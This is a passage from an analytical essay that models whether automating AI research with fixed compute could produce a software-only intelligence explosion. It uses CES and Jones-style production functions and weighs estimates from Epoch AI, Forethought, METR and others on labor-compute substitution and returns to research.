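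Better records of compute would narrow the possible explanations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate their compute and how much of their research AI performs. If the records showed that experiment compute had stayed on trend, only the first and fourth explanations would remain.

However, if labor and experiment compute both rose 2.5-fold, even perfect records could not distinguish the second explanation from the third, because when both inputs grow by the same factor, a CES function gives the same increase in output for any value of σ. Laboratories that keep their inputs in balance produce this kind of data.

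The weeks after a new AI model arrives are therefore the most informative, since labor has jumped but the supply of chips has not yet increased to match. According to Brinsa, METR collected the dates on which new models became available to most Anthropic employees. If research sped up soon after those dates, before the company had moved more chips to experiments, that would be evidence that labor alone was limiting progress. If research sped up only after the company moved the chips, compute was limiting progress too.

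## How fast research could go with compute held fixed

In a software-only takeoff, AI labor would keep growing while the laboratory got no new chips. If σ is below 1, research would then have a maximum speed, no matter how many AI researchers were added.

### The speed ceiling

The maximum follows from the CES function. With compute fixed at its starting level of 1, the pace of research is:

Y = (a·L^ρ + 1 − a)^(1/ρ)

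When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. With unlimited labor, only the compute term is left:

maximum pace = (1 − a)^(1/ρ)

For example, if labor and compute have equal weights and ρ is −0.5, the maximum is 0.5^(−2), or 4 times the starting pace. When ρ is 0 (the Cobb-Douglas case), the pace is L^a and has no maximum. The table shows the pace for different amounts of labor, again with equal weights.

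| ρ | σ | 10× labor | 900× labor | 1,000,000× labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | 1,000 | No maximum |

With ten times the labor, the pace is between 1.8 and 3.2 in every row, so a laboratory could increase its labor tenfold without learning which row describes it. Reaching half the maximum pace takes 17 times the labor at ρ = −0.4, but about 14,000 times at ρ = −0.2.

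The ceiling depends as much on the weights as on ρ. If labor's elasticity today is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 4.2. If the elasticity is 0.75, the ceiling rises to 1,024. Most people in the debate assume equal weights and argue only about ρ, although laboratories' accounts are compatible with a labor elasticity anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.64.

### The argument from manufacturing

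Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a software-only takeoff would probably stop early. Epoch AI would consider such a takeoff about as likely as not if research needed only researchers' effort, but it thinks research also needs data from experiments. Among the areas of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that this pattern doesn't show whether compute and researcher effort are complements.

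For that, it turns to other industries, and mainly to Oberfield and Raval's σ of 0.7 for US manufacturing. It concludes that a σ this low would end a takeoff before efficiency had improved tenfold. With equal weights, a σ of exactly 0.7 implies a ceiling of about 5. (The usual figure of almost 6 comes from rounding ρ to −0.4.)

But a ceiling on research speed doesn't limit total progress. A laboratory working at five times its present pace could still improve efficiency tenfold within months, unless new ideas became much harder to find. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore requires diminishing returns as well as a ceiling on speed.

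Epoch AI also points out that programming libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools had already automated parts of research without dramatically speeding it up. This evidence is weaker now that METR has found that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before. Epoch AI describes all its evidence as low-quality and says it can't rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research.

### Replies to the argument

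Tom Davidson answered Epoch AI in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100, but he considers those estimates a weak guide to AI research.

There is good reason to distrust the exact ceilings, because the estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. A takeoff would change the ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the CES function over such a range. The true ceiling could be lower or higher, since σ could as easily fall as rise at ratios outside the observed range.

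Davidson has a reason to expect σ to rise. Economists tend to find a higher σ over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually invent production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks. However, some of that reorganization would take compute. For instance, to rely on smaller experiments, a laboratory has to run some large ones to find out which small ones it can trust.

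In the extreme case, AI systems doing research could work through a neural network's calculations in their own reasoning instead of running the experiment, so labor can in principle replace compute. But these systems run on chips, and doing the calculations this way would use far more compute than the experiment.

Davidson also argues that economic data describe changes in the number of workers, while a takeoff would make workers smarter and faster as well. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

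Whether smarter workers can get past the ceiling depends on what they do better. If one excellent researcher does the work of fifty ordinary ones, that only increases L, and the ceiling doesn't change. If the excellent researcher learns twice as much from each experiment, the ceiling doubles, as it would if compute doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating experiment compute as a possible bottleneck only if compute strongly complements the capabilities of AI models. In Jaffe and Sherburn's results, Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts, which suggests that greater capability reduces the compute needed. An efficiency gain of that size would raise a ceiling from 5.7 to 13.

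Davidson also infers ρ from plausible values of the ceiling. With unlimited labor, a laboratory could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize all its code. It could also run experiments at smaller scales, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory. Davidson therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0.

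This is a judgment about the quantity in dispute, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling. Anthropic's recent progress gives some evidence against the lowest values. If its software progress is really 2.5 times as fast as before, and its experiment compute has only followed its earlier trend, a ceiling of 2 is too low, though a ceiling of 6 is still possible. Calculating ρ from the ceiling also assumes equal weights on labor and compute. If labor's elasticity is 0.25, a ceiling of 30 requires ρ to be about −0.08.

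Davidson's "strongest link" argument is that AI can keep improving as long as one route to progress stays open, which would remove the ceiling. Suppose 90% of today's progress comes from research with ρ = −0.4, and 10% comes from a route where progress grows with the square root of labor. With 900 times the labor, progress would be 7.3 times as fast, compared with 4.8 times without the second route. With a million times the labor, it would be about 105 times as fast, almost entirely because of the second route.

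This works only if the open route doesn't run out of improvements. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports tests on a small, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at any scale together cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 3.5, whereas advances that depend on large amounts of compute can cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. If the open route offered only a few more 3.5-fold gains, it would not keep a takeoff going for long. But Josephson tested only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, while Davidson's examples of open routes include scaffolding.

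### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, which take less compute as algorithms improve. In the CES function, the ceiling is proportional to the number of experiments the lab can run. If better software lets the same chips run ten times as many experiments, a ceiling of 5.7 becomes 57. If software multiplies experiments as fast as it multiplies AI labor, their ratio stays constant and σ makes no difference.

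Sceptics can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, for example those using at least 1% of the compute of the largest training run. In a takeoff, the laboratory's stock of chips and its largest possible run both stop growing, so the number of near-frontier experiments is fixed and, on this view, the ceiling does not change.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the limited data suggest that a software-only takeoff is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they find it unclear whether experiments have to grow this way.

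Davidson doubts that they do, but he gave one of the best arguments that they might in the online discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland. Davidson asks whether researchers could have developed tool use or reasoning models using only models the size of GPT-2, however many experiments they ran. Such models may be too weak for these methods to have any visible effect, in which case researchers would learn nothing from more experiments.

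Other methods work on small models and then fail on large ones. One participant quoted an interview in which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas said that changes that help at smaller scales can hurt at larger ones, and that nobody knows in advance whether a trend will hold. The participant, who had no inside knowledge, guessed that laboratories usually test a new method with at least 1% of the final run's compute before they adopt it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse at small scales but better at large ones, in which case a laboratory that ran only small experiments would reject them.

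Researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve the methods for doing so. Small experiments may also reveal an advance that reaches its full value only at scale. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was clear in Gundlach and colleagues' small models.

Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a method that reduces the memory a model needs. Its benefits weren't apparent when researchers tested it on small models in 2019. But a researcher can calculate how much memory a large model will need without training it, so in this case careful thought could have replaced a large experiment.

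Josephson's answer to Davidson suggests a middle position. At a leading laboratory, a "small" experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to identify promising methods without constantly running experiments near frontier scale. If experiments need to be large only in absolute terms, not relative to frontier runs, compute is much less of a constraint. A laboratory with a million chips could run 10,000 experiments at once on 100 chips each, and each would become more informative as algorithms improved.

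A laboratory could also make its largest run smaller. Greenblatt suggests that automated researchers could aim for a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, perhaps a thousandth of the largest run they could do, and run many experiments near that size. The laboratory would give up the equivalent of a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. If research then went ten times as fast, it would make up the loss in about five months. Davidson finds this strategy plausible. It would fail if the abilities the laboratory wanted to improve didn't appear at the smaller size.

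### What the past decade can show

Davidson disputes the near-frontier objection with evidence from the past ten years. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so near-frontier experiments became scarcer, but there was no evident slowdown in progress.

This doesn't refute the objection, because the number of researchers grew over the same period. If labor was the tighter limit, a laboratory could lose some of its near-frontier experiments without slowing down much, and still have too few of them once it had 900 times the labor. The number of such experiments at each laboratory may not be small, either. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI's other research and development compute in 2024 was enough for about 900 experiments, each using 1% as much compute as all its final training runs combined.

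It is also unclear how much algorithmic progress there was apart from the growth in hardware. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured gains to methods that work better at larger scales. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites two estimates of how quickly image recognition became more efficient. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months when measuring progress toward a fixed level of ability. The slower rate is probably the better guide to a takeoff, because researchers could no longer look for easy improvements at each new scale of hardware.

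Greenblatt instead takes the same history as evidence that compute and labor are not poor substitutes. Compute for AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, while labor has grown much less. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck at some point.

For example, suppose that since 2012 labor has grown a thousandfold and compute ten-millionfold, and that each has an elasticity of 0.5 today. At ρ = −0.4, labor's elasticity in 2012 would have been about 0.02, so doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 2%, which is hard to believe. At ρ = −0.2, labor's elasticity would have been 0.14 and the gain about 10%, which is low but not absurd. Greenblatt's argument therefore counts heavily against the manufacturing estimate,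 but not against all of Davidson's preferred range.

The calculation assumes that total compute is the relevant input. Davidson objects that this is a "strawman" of the sceptics' view, because the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow over that period. If that number stayed constant while effective labor grew tenfold, a ρ of −0.4 would imply a reasonable labor elasticity of 0.72 in 2012.

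Greenblatt doubts that the relevant frontier moved as training runs grew, because the goal is very capable AI at whatever scale that requires. A strict version of the near-frontier view would also make past discoveries irrelevant to future models, yet laboratories still use Transformers and mixture-of-experts models. Another participant defended a weaker version, in which old discoveries keep their value but new ones take more and more resources to find. This version seems closest to the evidence, and it agrees with Barnett's finding that the compute used per discovery grew, but more slowly than training runs did.

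In a thought experiment about labor, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine companies with the same total compute, 10 million H100-years. SlowCorp has 800 ordinary researchers and one week to use the compute. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and a year. AutomatedCorp has 50 years and 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the world's best human researchers. Most readers will expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, which suggests that AutomatedCorp would achieve far more than NormalCorp.

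But this inference works only if gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, and when σ is below 1, cutting labor slows research more than increasing it by the same factor speeds it up. At ρ = −0.4, with equal weights, a lab with a fiftieth of its labor would work 14 times slower, while one with 50 times its labor would work only 3.5 times faster. A sceptic can therefore agree that SlowCorp would do terribly and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

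Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate part of this answer. A company that balances its spending will be near the point where labor and compute matter equally, so the present mix might be special. They respond that companies can't buy much faster or much better people at any price, so nobody chose the present level of human ability. Another reader objected that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and no methods designed for using them. A fairer comparison would let SlowCorp develop under those conditions from the start, but how it would do is then very hard to guess.

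### From the pace of research to the feedback loop

The CES function gives the pace of research at one moment, but in a takeoff each discovery also changes the inputs to the next. Economists often describe such processes with a model by Charles Jones, in which the growth of knowledge depends on research effort and on how much people have already discovered. Forethought uses a version of it for AI software. If S is the level of software and R is the combined input from labor and compute, then:

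growth rate of S = constant × R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Forethought sets R = L^α · C^(1−α), holds compute fixed and assumes that AI labor grows in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λα − β), so progress accelerates if λα is greater than β. With Forethought's median values of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before.

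This version assumes that σ is 1, as does METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which also combines labor and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function. In that model, the tasks humans still do limit how much labor can speed up. If AI does 99% of the work almost instantly, labor speeds up at most 100-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead uses a Jones model in which experiment compute is the only input, so more AI labor would have no effect.

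The two approaches are compatible, because R can be a CES function. Progress then accelerates only while labor's elasticity is above β/λ, which is about 0.42 with Forethought's values. If labor's elasticity starts at 0.5 and σ is 0.7, the acceleration ends once labor has grown 2.2-fold. This may explain why Epoch AI expected a takeoff to end before efficiency improved tenfold. With the same starting elasticity, the acceleration ends after labor grows 5.4-fold at ρ = −0.2, or 29-fold at ρ = −0.1.

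Research would still be faster than before, but each doubling of software would take longer than the last. So Davidson's preferred range of ρ is less favorable to a lasting acceleration than the high ceilings suggest. But the result is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.15, the acceleration at ρ = −0.2 would continue until labor had grown 243-fold.

Experiments that use less compute could matter more than any of this. Suppose each doubling of software multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^κ, where κ is 0 if only near-frontier experiments are useful and 1 if small experiments are just as good. Near the ceiling, R grows in proportion to the number of experiments, so progress keeps accelerating if κλ is greater than β. With Forethought's values, this requires κ to be above 0.42, however low σ is. Finding out how well small experiments predict large ones may therefore be more useful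 than a better estimate of σ, for which Whitfill and Wu obtained both 2.58 and −0.10.

### The size of the burst

If experiments keep needing as much compute, cheap AI labor brings a burst of faster research, and then compute becomes the main limit. In a laboratory that follows the law of the minimum and starts with some spare chips, this is exactly serial limitation, because labor limits research first and compute limits it later.

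Under a CES function, the change is gradual and both inputs matter from the start. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, doubling either labor or compute today would speed up research by 38%. After a 900-fold increase in labor, doubling labor again would add only 4%, while doubling compute would add 90%.

The table shows how fast software progress would be with 900 times the labor and the same experiment compute. The second column uses equal elasticities, and the third uses a labor elasticity of 0.25, close to labor's share of spending at MiniMax and Z.ai.

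| Assumption | Labor elasticity 0.5 | Labor elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 4.8× | 1.9× |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 10× | 2.8× |
| Cobb-Douglas, with duplicated effort | 15× | 3.9× |
| Cobb-Douglas | 30× | 5.5× |

The third row follows Forethought's calculation, which treats the 900-fold increase as 30 times as many researchers who each think 30 times as fast. It discounts only the increase in headcount for duplicated effort.

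Forethought also converted researchers' guesses into software speed-ups. When its interviewers asked five researchers directly about the effect of 900 times the labor, the answers implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, but answers about each source of speed-up separately implied 28 times. With equal elasticities, the lower figure matches a ρ of −0.2 and the higher one is close to Cobb-Douglas, so these guesses don't settle the question either. Forethought adopted a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

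Some of that burst has already happened. Forethought compared it with the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024, and expected that weaker AI systems might find many of the easy improvements before full automation. The AI workers would also need chips. If running them took half of a laboratory's experiment compute, the Cobb-Douglas burst with equal elasticities would fall from 30 to 21, and the one at ρ = −0.4 would fall from 4.8 to 2.5.

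Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) in under a year with no new hardware. Forethought assumes that training efficiency has recently doubled every six months, so an explosion would require software progress to average more than eight times its recent pace for a year. With equal weights and experiments that don't get cheaper, that pace is impossible at ρ = −0.4. At ρ = −0.2, 900 times the labor would be just enough at first, but progress would fall below that pace as improvements became harder to find, unless labor kept growing quickly. Davidson puts the chance of such an explosion at 10% to 40%.

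## Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

When AI takes over research from people, a laboratory's labor multiplies and its research gets a one-time speed-up. A takeoff also requires each software improvement to add enough AI labor to make the next one arrive sooner, even though the next one is harder to find. Otherwise, the burst of fast research gradually fades.

A temporary speedup can still produce a lot of extra progress. Suppose automation makes software progress eight times as fast, which is Forethought's median guess. Forethought assumes that software had been doubling every three months, counting gains in both capability and efficiency, so it would now double in about 11 days. If each doubling of cumulative research labor produces only 0.6 doublings of software, each software doubling takes 15% longer than the last in Forethought's model. The laboratory returns to its old pace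 after about 18 months, but by then software has doubled 15 times, compared with six times at the old pace.

If a doubling of labor produces 1.2 doublings of software, each doubling takes 3% less time than the last, so even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 11 months. Software can't become infinitely good, so Forethought assumes that these returns fall as software approaches a limit. With its median figures, progress starts to slow once training efficiency has risen about 70-fold. Allowing for uncertainty in all these numbers, many of them guesses, Forethought estimates a 60% chance that a takeoff would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.

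### The condition for acceleration

The equation behind these figures is a version of the Jones model from the previous section. With A for the level of software and s for labor's output elasticity, it is:

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × (compute^(1−s) × labor^s)^λ

As before, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ accounts for duplicated effort. With compute fixed and AI labor growing in proportion to A, progress accelerates only if sλ > β, or equivalently s × λ/β > 1.

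The ratio λ/β is the returns to research. If it is 2, software doubles twice each time cumulative research input doubles. Multiplying the ratio by s gives the returns to labor alone, the relevant measure when compute is fixed. If s is one third, a laboratory with a λ/β of 2 would have returns to labor of only 0.67, instead of the 2 it would have if labor were the only input, and its burst would fade.

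### Estimates of the returns to research

When software and research inputs both grow at steady rates, λ/β is the growth rate of software divided by that of the inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists estimates of λ/β for three areas of AI. The table adds what each estimate would be with a labor share of one third, and the labor share at which the returns to labor would reach 1.

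| Area | λ/β | Range | With s = 1/3 | Labor share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.28 | Impossible |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.42 | 79% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.63 | 53% |

All three central estimates fall well below 1 after the correction. Only the top of the range for language models still passes, at 1.07.

The estimates for vision and language models use the number of published papers to measure research input, which misses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, a technique developed largely in computer vision. If the true inputs include slower-growing academic fields, λ/β is higher than the value in the table.

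Figures from laboratories give a lower value. If software efficiency triples each year, its logarithmic growth rate is 1.1. Tadepalli reports a logarithmic growth rate of 0.85 a year for OpenAI's staff and uses about 1.3 for compute spending. With a weight of two thirds on compute and one third on labor, total inputs grow at 1.15, so λ/β is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. If compute were fixed, the returns to labor would be only a third of that, or 0.32.

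The size of the correction depends on how much experimentation grew in the past. Dividing software growth by the growth in researchers alone attributes to researchers some progress that extra compute helped to produce. If compute grew as fast as the number of researchers, the estimate should be divided by three. At OpenAI's growth rates, compute grew faster, so the estimate should be divided by about four. But if only near-frontier experiments count, and their number stayed the same, researchers made that progress without more experiments, and no correction is needed. Sceptics who think only near-frontier experiments count therefore have to give up the threefold correction.

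Forethought takes a position close to this. It starts with returns of 1.4 for computer vision and doubles them, because better training methods make models smarter as well as cheaper. It raises the result to 4 to account for improvements made after training, then lowers it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing. This reduction is only a quarter partly because Forethought thinks the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't risen. It then lowers the estimate to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI takes over.

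The 1.2 already includes labor's share, so dividing it by three would count the compute correction twice. The 1.2 also depends on the doubling for smarter models, without which the same steps would give a result below 1.

### Cheaper experiments and labor's shrinking share

The analysis so far assumes that better software increases only labor. If it also reduces the compute needed per experiment at the same rate, both inputs grow in proportion to A, and the condition relaxes to λ/β greater than 1. If σ is below 1 and experiments still need as much compute, labor's share shrinks as labor grows, and the loop weakens. The table combines the two questions. Its middle column follows the conditions that Whitfill and Wu derive for fixed compute.

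| Elasticity of substitution | Experiments cost as much as before | Experiments get cheaper as fast as AI labor |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | β must be below 0 | λ/β must be above 1 |
| σ = 1 | s × λ/β must be above 1 | λ/β must be above 1 |
| σ above 1 | λ/β must be above 1 | λ/β must be above 1 |

A β below 0 would mean that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

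A feedback loop can fade long before research approaches its speed ceiling. With a σ of 0.5 and Forethought's median values, a laboratory's returns to labor start at 1.2 but fall to 0.8 by the time labor has doubled, so progress stops accelerating before software has doubled.

The truth probably lies between the two columns. If each doubling of software multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^κ, as in the previous section, the condition for σ = 1 becomes:

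(s + (1 − s)κ) × λ/β > 1

With a labor share of one third, the central estimate for language models satisfies this condition if κ is above 0.29, and the central estimate for computer vision satisfies it if κ is above 0.69. If σ is below 1, labor's share eventually stops helping, and κ has to exceed 0.53 for language models or 0.79 for computer vision.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. That supports a κ above 0, but it doesn't show that κ is high enough to sustain the feedback loop.

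Two things suggest a low κ. First, many experiments are training runs, while AI workers are finished models. Storing a finished model's numbers at lower precision lets the same compute run more workers, but it doesn't reduce the compute that training experiments need. Second, Josephson finds that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to discover and test.

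If every experiment has to be close to the size of the largest training run, κ is 0. Whitfill and Wu explain that the effect of better algorithms then cancels out, since they increase the effective compute of the experiments and of the largest run by the same factor. A laboratory could avoid this by pausing work on more capable models and using each efficiency gain to train a model of the same ability with less compute, which would shrink its experiments too. This would work only as long as improvements found at that fixed level of ability still helped more capable models.

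### A model with several loops

The simple equation has one route from better software to faster research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* draws the process as a network in which each arrow has an elasticity. The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it. The sum of the strengths of all the paths is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when software gets 1% better. Progress accelerates if this sum is above 1.

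The basic network has two paths. Existing software directly affects how easily researchers find the next improvement, and better software also makes AI models more capable, so they are better at finding improvements. In the simple equation, the first path has strength 1 − β and the second has strength sλ. Their sum is above 1 exactly when sλ is greater than β, so the condition is the same.

The network also shows where shortages weaken the loop. Human labor can limit progress if AI helps with only some parts of research, for example because it lacks good judgment about what to try. This weakens the link from capable models to new algorithms, as does a shortage of compute for experiments or of chips to run AI workers. Shortages of data or training compute weaken the link from new algorithms to capable models. A laboratory with plenty of researchers and experiments could still stall if its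 models had too little good data to learn from.

Some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered training text. Others find that most past improvements helped models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely.

Uneven progress can also cut an acceleration short. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even an infinite improvement in that process would make training only twice as efficient. AI may also get much better at work that a computer can check quickly, such as optimizing code, without improving as much at other work in the economy.

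In another feedback loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This loop isn't part of a software-only takeoff, but it could relieve the shortages that would end one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the wider economic loops as likely to be slower and leaves them out of its numerical estimate.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

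That estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Software efficiency and research input have both grown about threefold a year, so λ/β is about 1. Making training 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. For progress to accelerate, each extra point must therefore increase research effort by about 15% (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

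The observed gain in engineers' productivity is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, and (ln 4)/16 is about 0.09. In the simple equation, s × λ/β is about 0.6, but a takeoff requires more than 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the loop appears to be getting stronger. That seems a reasonable reading, but the calculation could easily go the other way:

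- The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it measures labor rather than all research effort. If labor's elasticity is 0.5, a fourfold increase in labor only doubles research effort, and the gain per point is about 4%.
- The 9% is an average over 16 points. If the whole gain came in the last eight, the recent figure would be about 17%, above the threshold.
- Estimates of software progress vary. One puts it at tenfold a year when it includes every kind of method. The same calculation would then give a λ/β of about 2.1 and a threshold of only 7%.

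Experiments suggest that adding more AI labor of the same quality is less likely to produce a takeoff. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human programmers kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup. If other research is similar, a takeoff would have to come more from better AI researchers than from more copies of the same ones.

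### Replacing the remaining human tasks

Tadepalli's model asks when AI labor can take over from human labor. It divides research into tasks and tracks two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. (This σ describes substitution between research tasks, not between labor and experiment compute.)

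The feedback loop can sustain itself only if AI becomes more efficient and also learns to do more of the research tasks. If only efficiency improved, people would still have to do the other tasks. Unlimited AI labor would then increase research output at most about sixfold if AI could do half of all tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. If only capability improved, the laboratory would have to spread the same number of AI workers over more and more tasks. In the long run, progress depends on whichever of the two improves more slowly.

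Improvements in capability and in efficiency each have a return, similar to λ/β, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Progress can keep accelerating even if AI doesn't do every task, as long as the share that only people can do keeps shrinking fast enough.

The capability estimate comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli credits 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli also estimates, based on how long METR's test tasks take people, that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The 60% may be too high because the test tasks are easier to define and score than much real research.

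The estimate of the efficiency return divides annual efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale. It is very uncertain because the four sources behind the 0.92 range from 0.09 to 1.17. The lowest counts only gains that don't depend on scale, and using it alone would put the return at about 0.1.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, and the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs would.

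The model includes only the compute that runs AI workers. Tadepalli acknowledges that it omits experiment compute, one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Adding it could reverse the result. If experiment compute has two thirds of the weight, grew in the past as OpenAI's spending did, and then stops growing, the efficiency return falls from 1.07 to 0.27 and the capability return from 3.45 to 0.86, both too low for a takeoff. If experiments become cheaper as fast as AI labor does, the efficiency return is 0.80, close enough to 1 that the true value could be 1 or higher, given the uncertainty in the data.

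### What each kind of limitation implies

The four kinds of limitation lead to very different takeoffs. The table compares laboratories where AI does all the labor and the stock of chips is fixed. Each starts at a pace that would double software every six months. λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, as in Forethought's median case. Labor grows in proportion to software, and the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall. In the serial case, the laboratory has enough spare compute for 16 times its starting labor.

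| Limitation at the start | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, by labor | 5.3 months | 0.6 months | 1.9 years |
| Serial, labor first | 5.3 months | 5.9 months | 3.3 years |
| Independent, Cobb-Douglas, s = 1/2 | 5.9 months | 4.3 months | 4.2 years |
| Independent, Cobb-Douglas, s = 1/3 | 6.1 months | 8.3 months | 6.0 years |
| Independent, equal weights, σ = 0.5 | 6.0 months | 21 months | 9.2 years |
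| Single, by compute | 6.6 months | 31 months | 13.4 years |
| Simultaneous | 6.6 months | 31 months | 13.4 years |

The laboratory with serial limitation reaches a 1,000-fold gain sooner than the Cobb-Douglas laboratory with s = 1/2, although only the second has a self-sustaining loop. The serial laboratory accelerates quickly until it runs out of spare compute, at 2.6 times its starting pace. It then slows, returning to its starting pace just before the tenth doubling. Whether progress accelerates forever is therefore a poor guide to how much happens in the first few years.

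These figures leave out the jump in labor when AI first takes over. A 900-fold jump would use up the serial laboratory's spare compute at once. Its research would immediately become 5.3 times as fast, then slow down from that point on.

Reducing the compute each experiment needs would speed progress most in laboratories where extra labor alone helps least. If that compute fell as fast as the compute needed for AI labor, every laboratory in the table would reach a 1,000-fold gain in about 1.9 years or less, including the one with simultaneous co-limitation, which would otherwise take 13.4 years. A four-arm experiment that found no benefit from extra labor would therefore rule out a takeoff only if it also showed that better software doesn't increase the number of useful experiments a laboratory can run.

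The kind of limitation also determines which restrictions would slow progress.

| Limitation | Software-only takeoff if experiments don't get cheaper | Effect of cutting AI labor | Effect of cutting experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, by labor | Yes, if λ/β is above 1 | Slows progress at once | None until the spare compute is gone |
| Single, by compute | No, and no initial speed-up | None until the spare labor is gone | Slows progress at once |
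| Serial, labor first | A burst that fades | Slows the burst | Ends the burst sooner |
| Serial, compute first | No, because compute never grows | None until the spare labor is gone | Slows progress at once |
| Independent | Only if s × λ/β stays above 1 | Slows progress at once | Slows progress at once |
| Simultaneous | No, and no initial speed-up | Slows progress at once | Slows progress at once |

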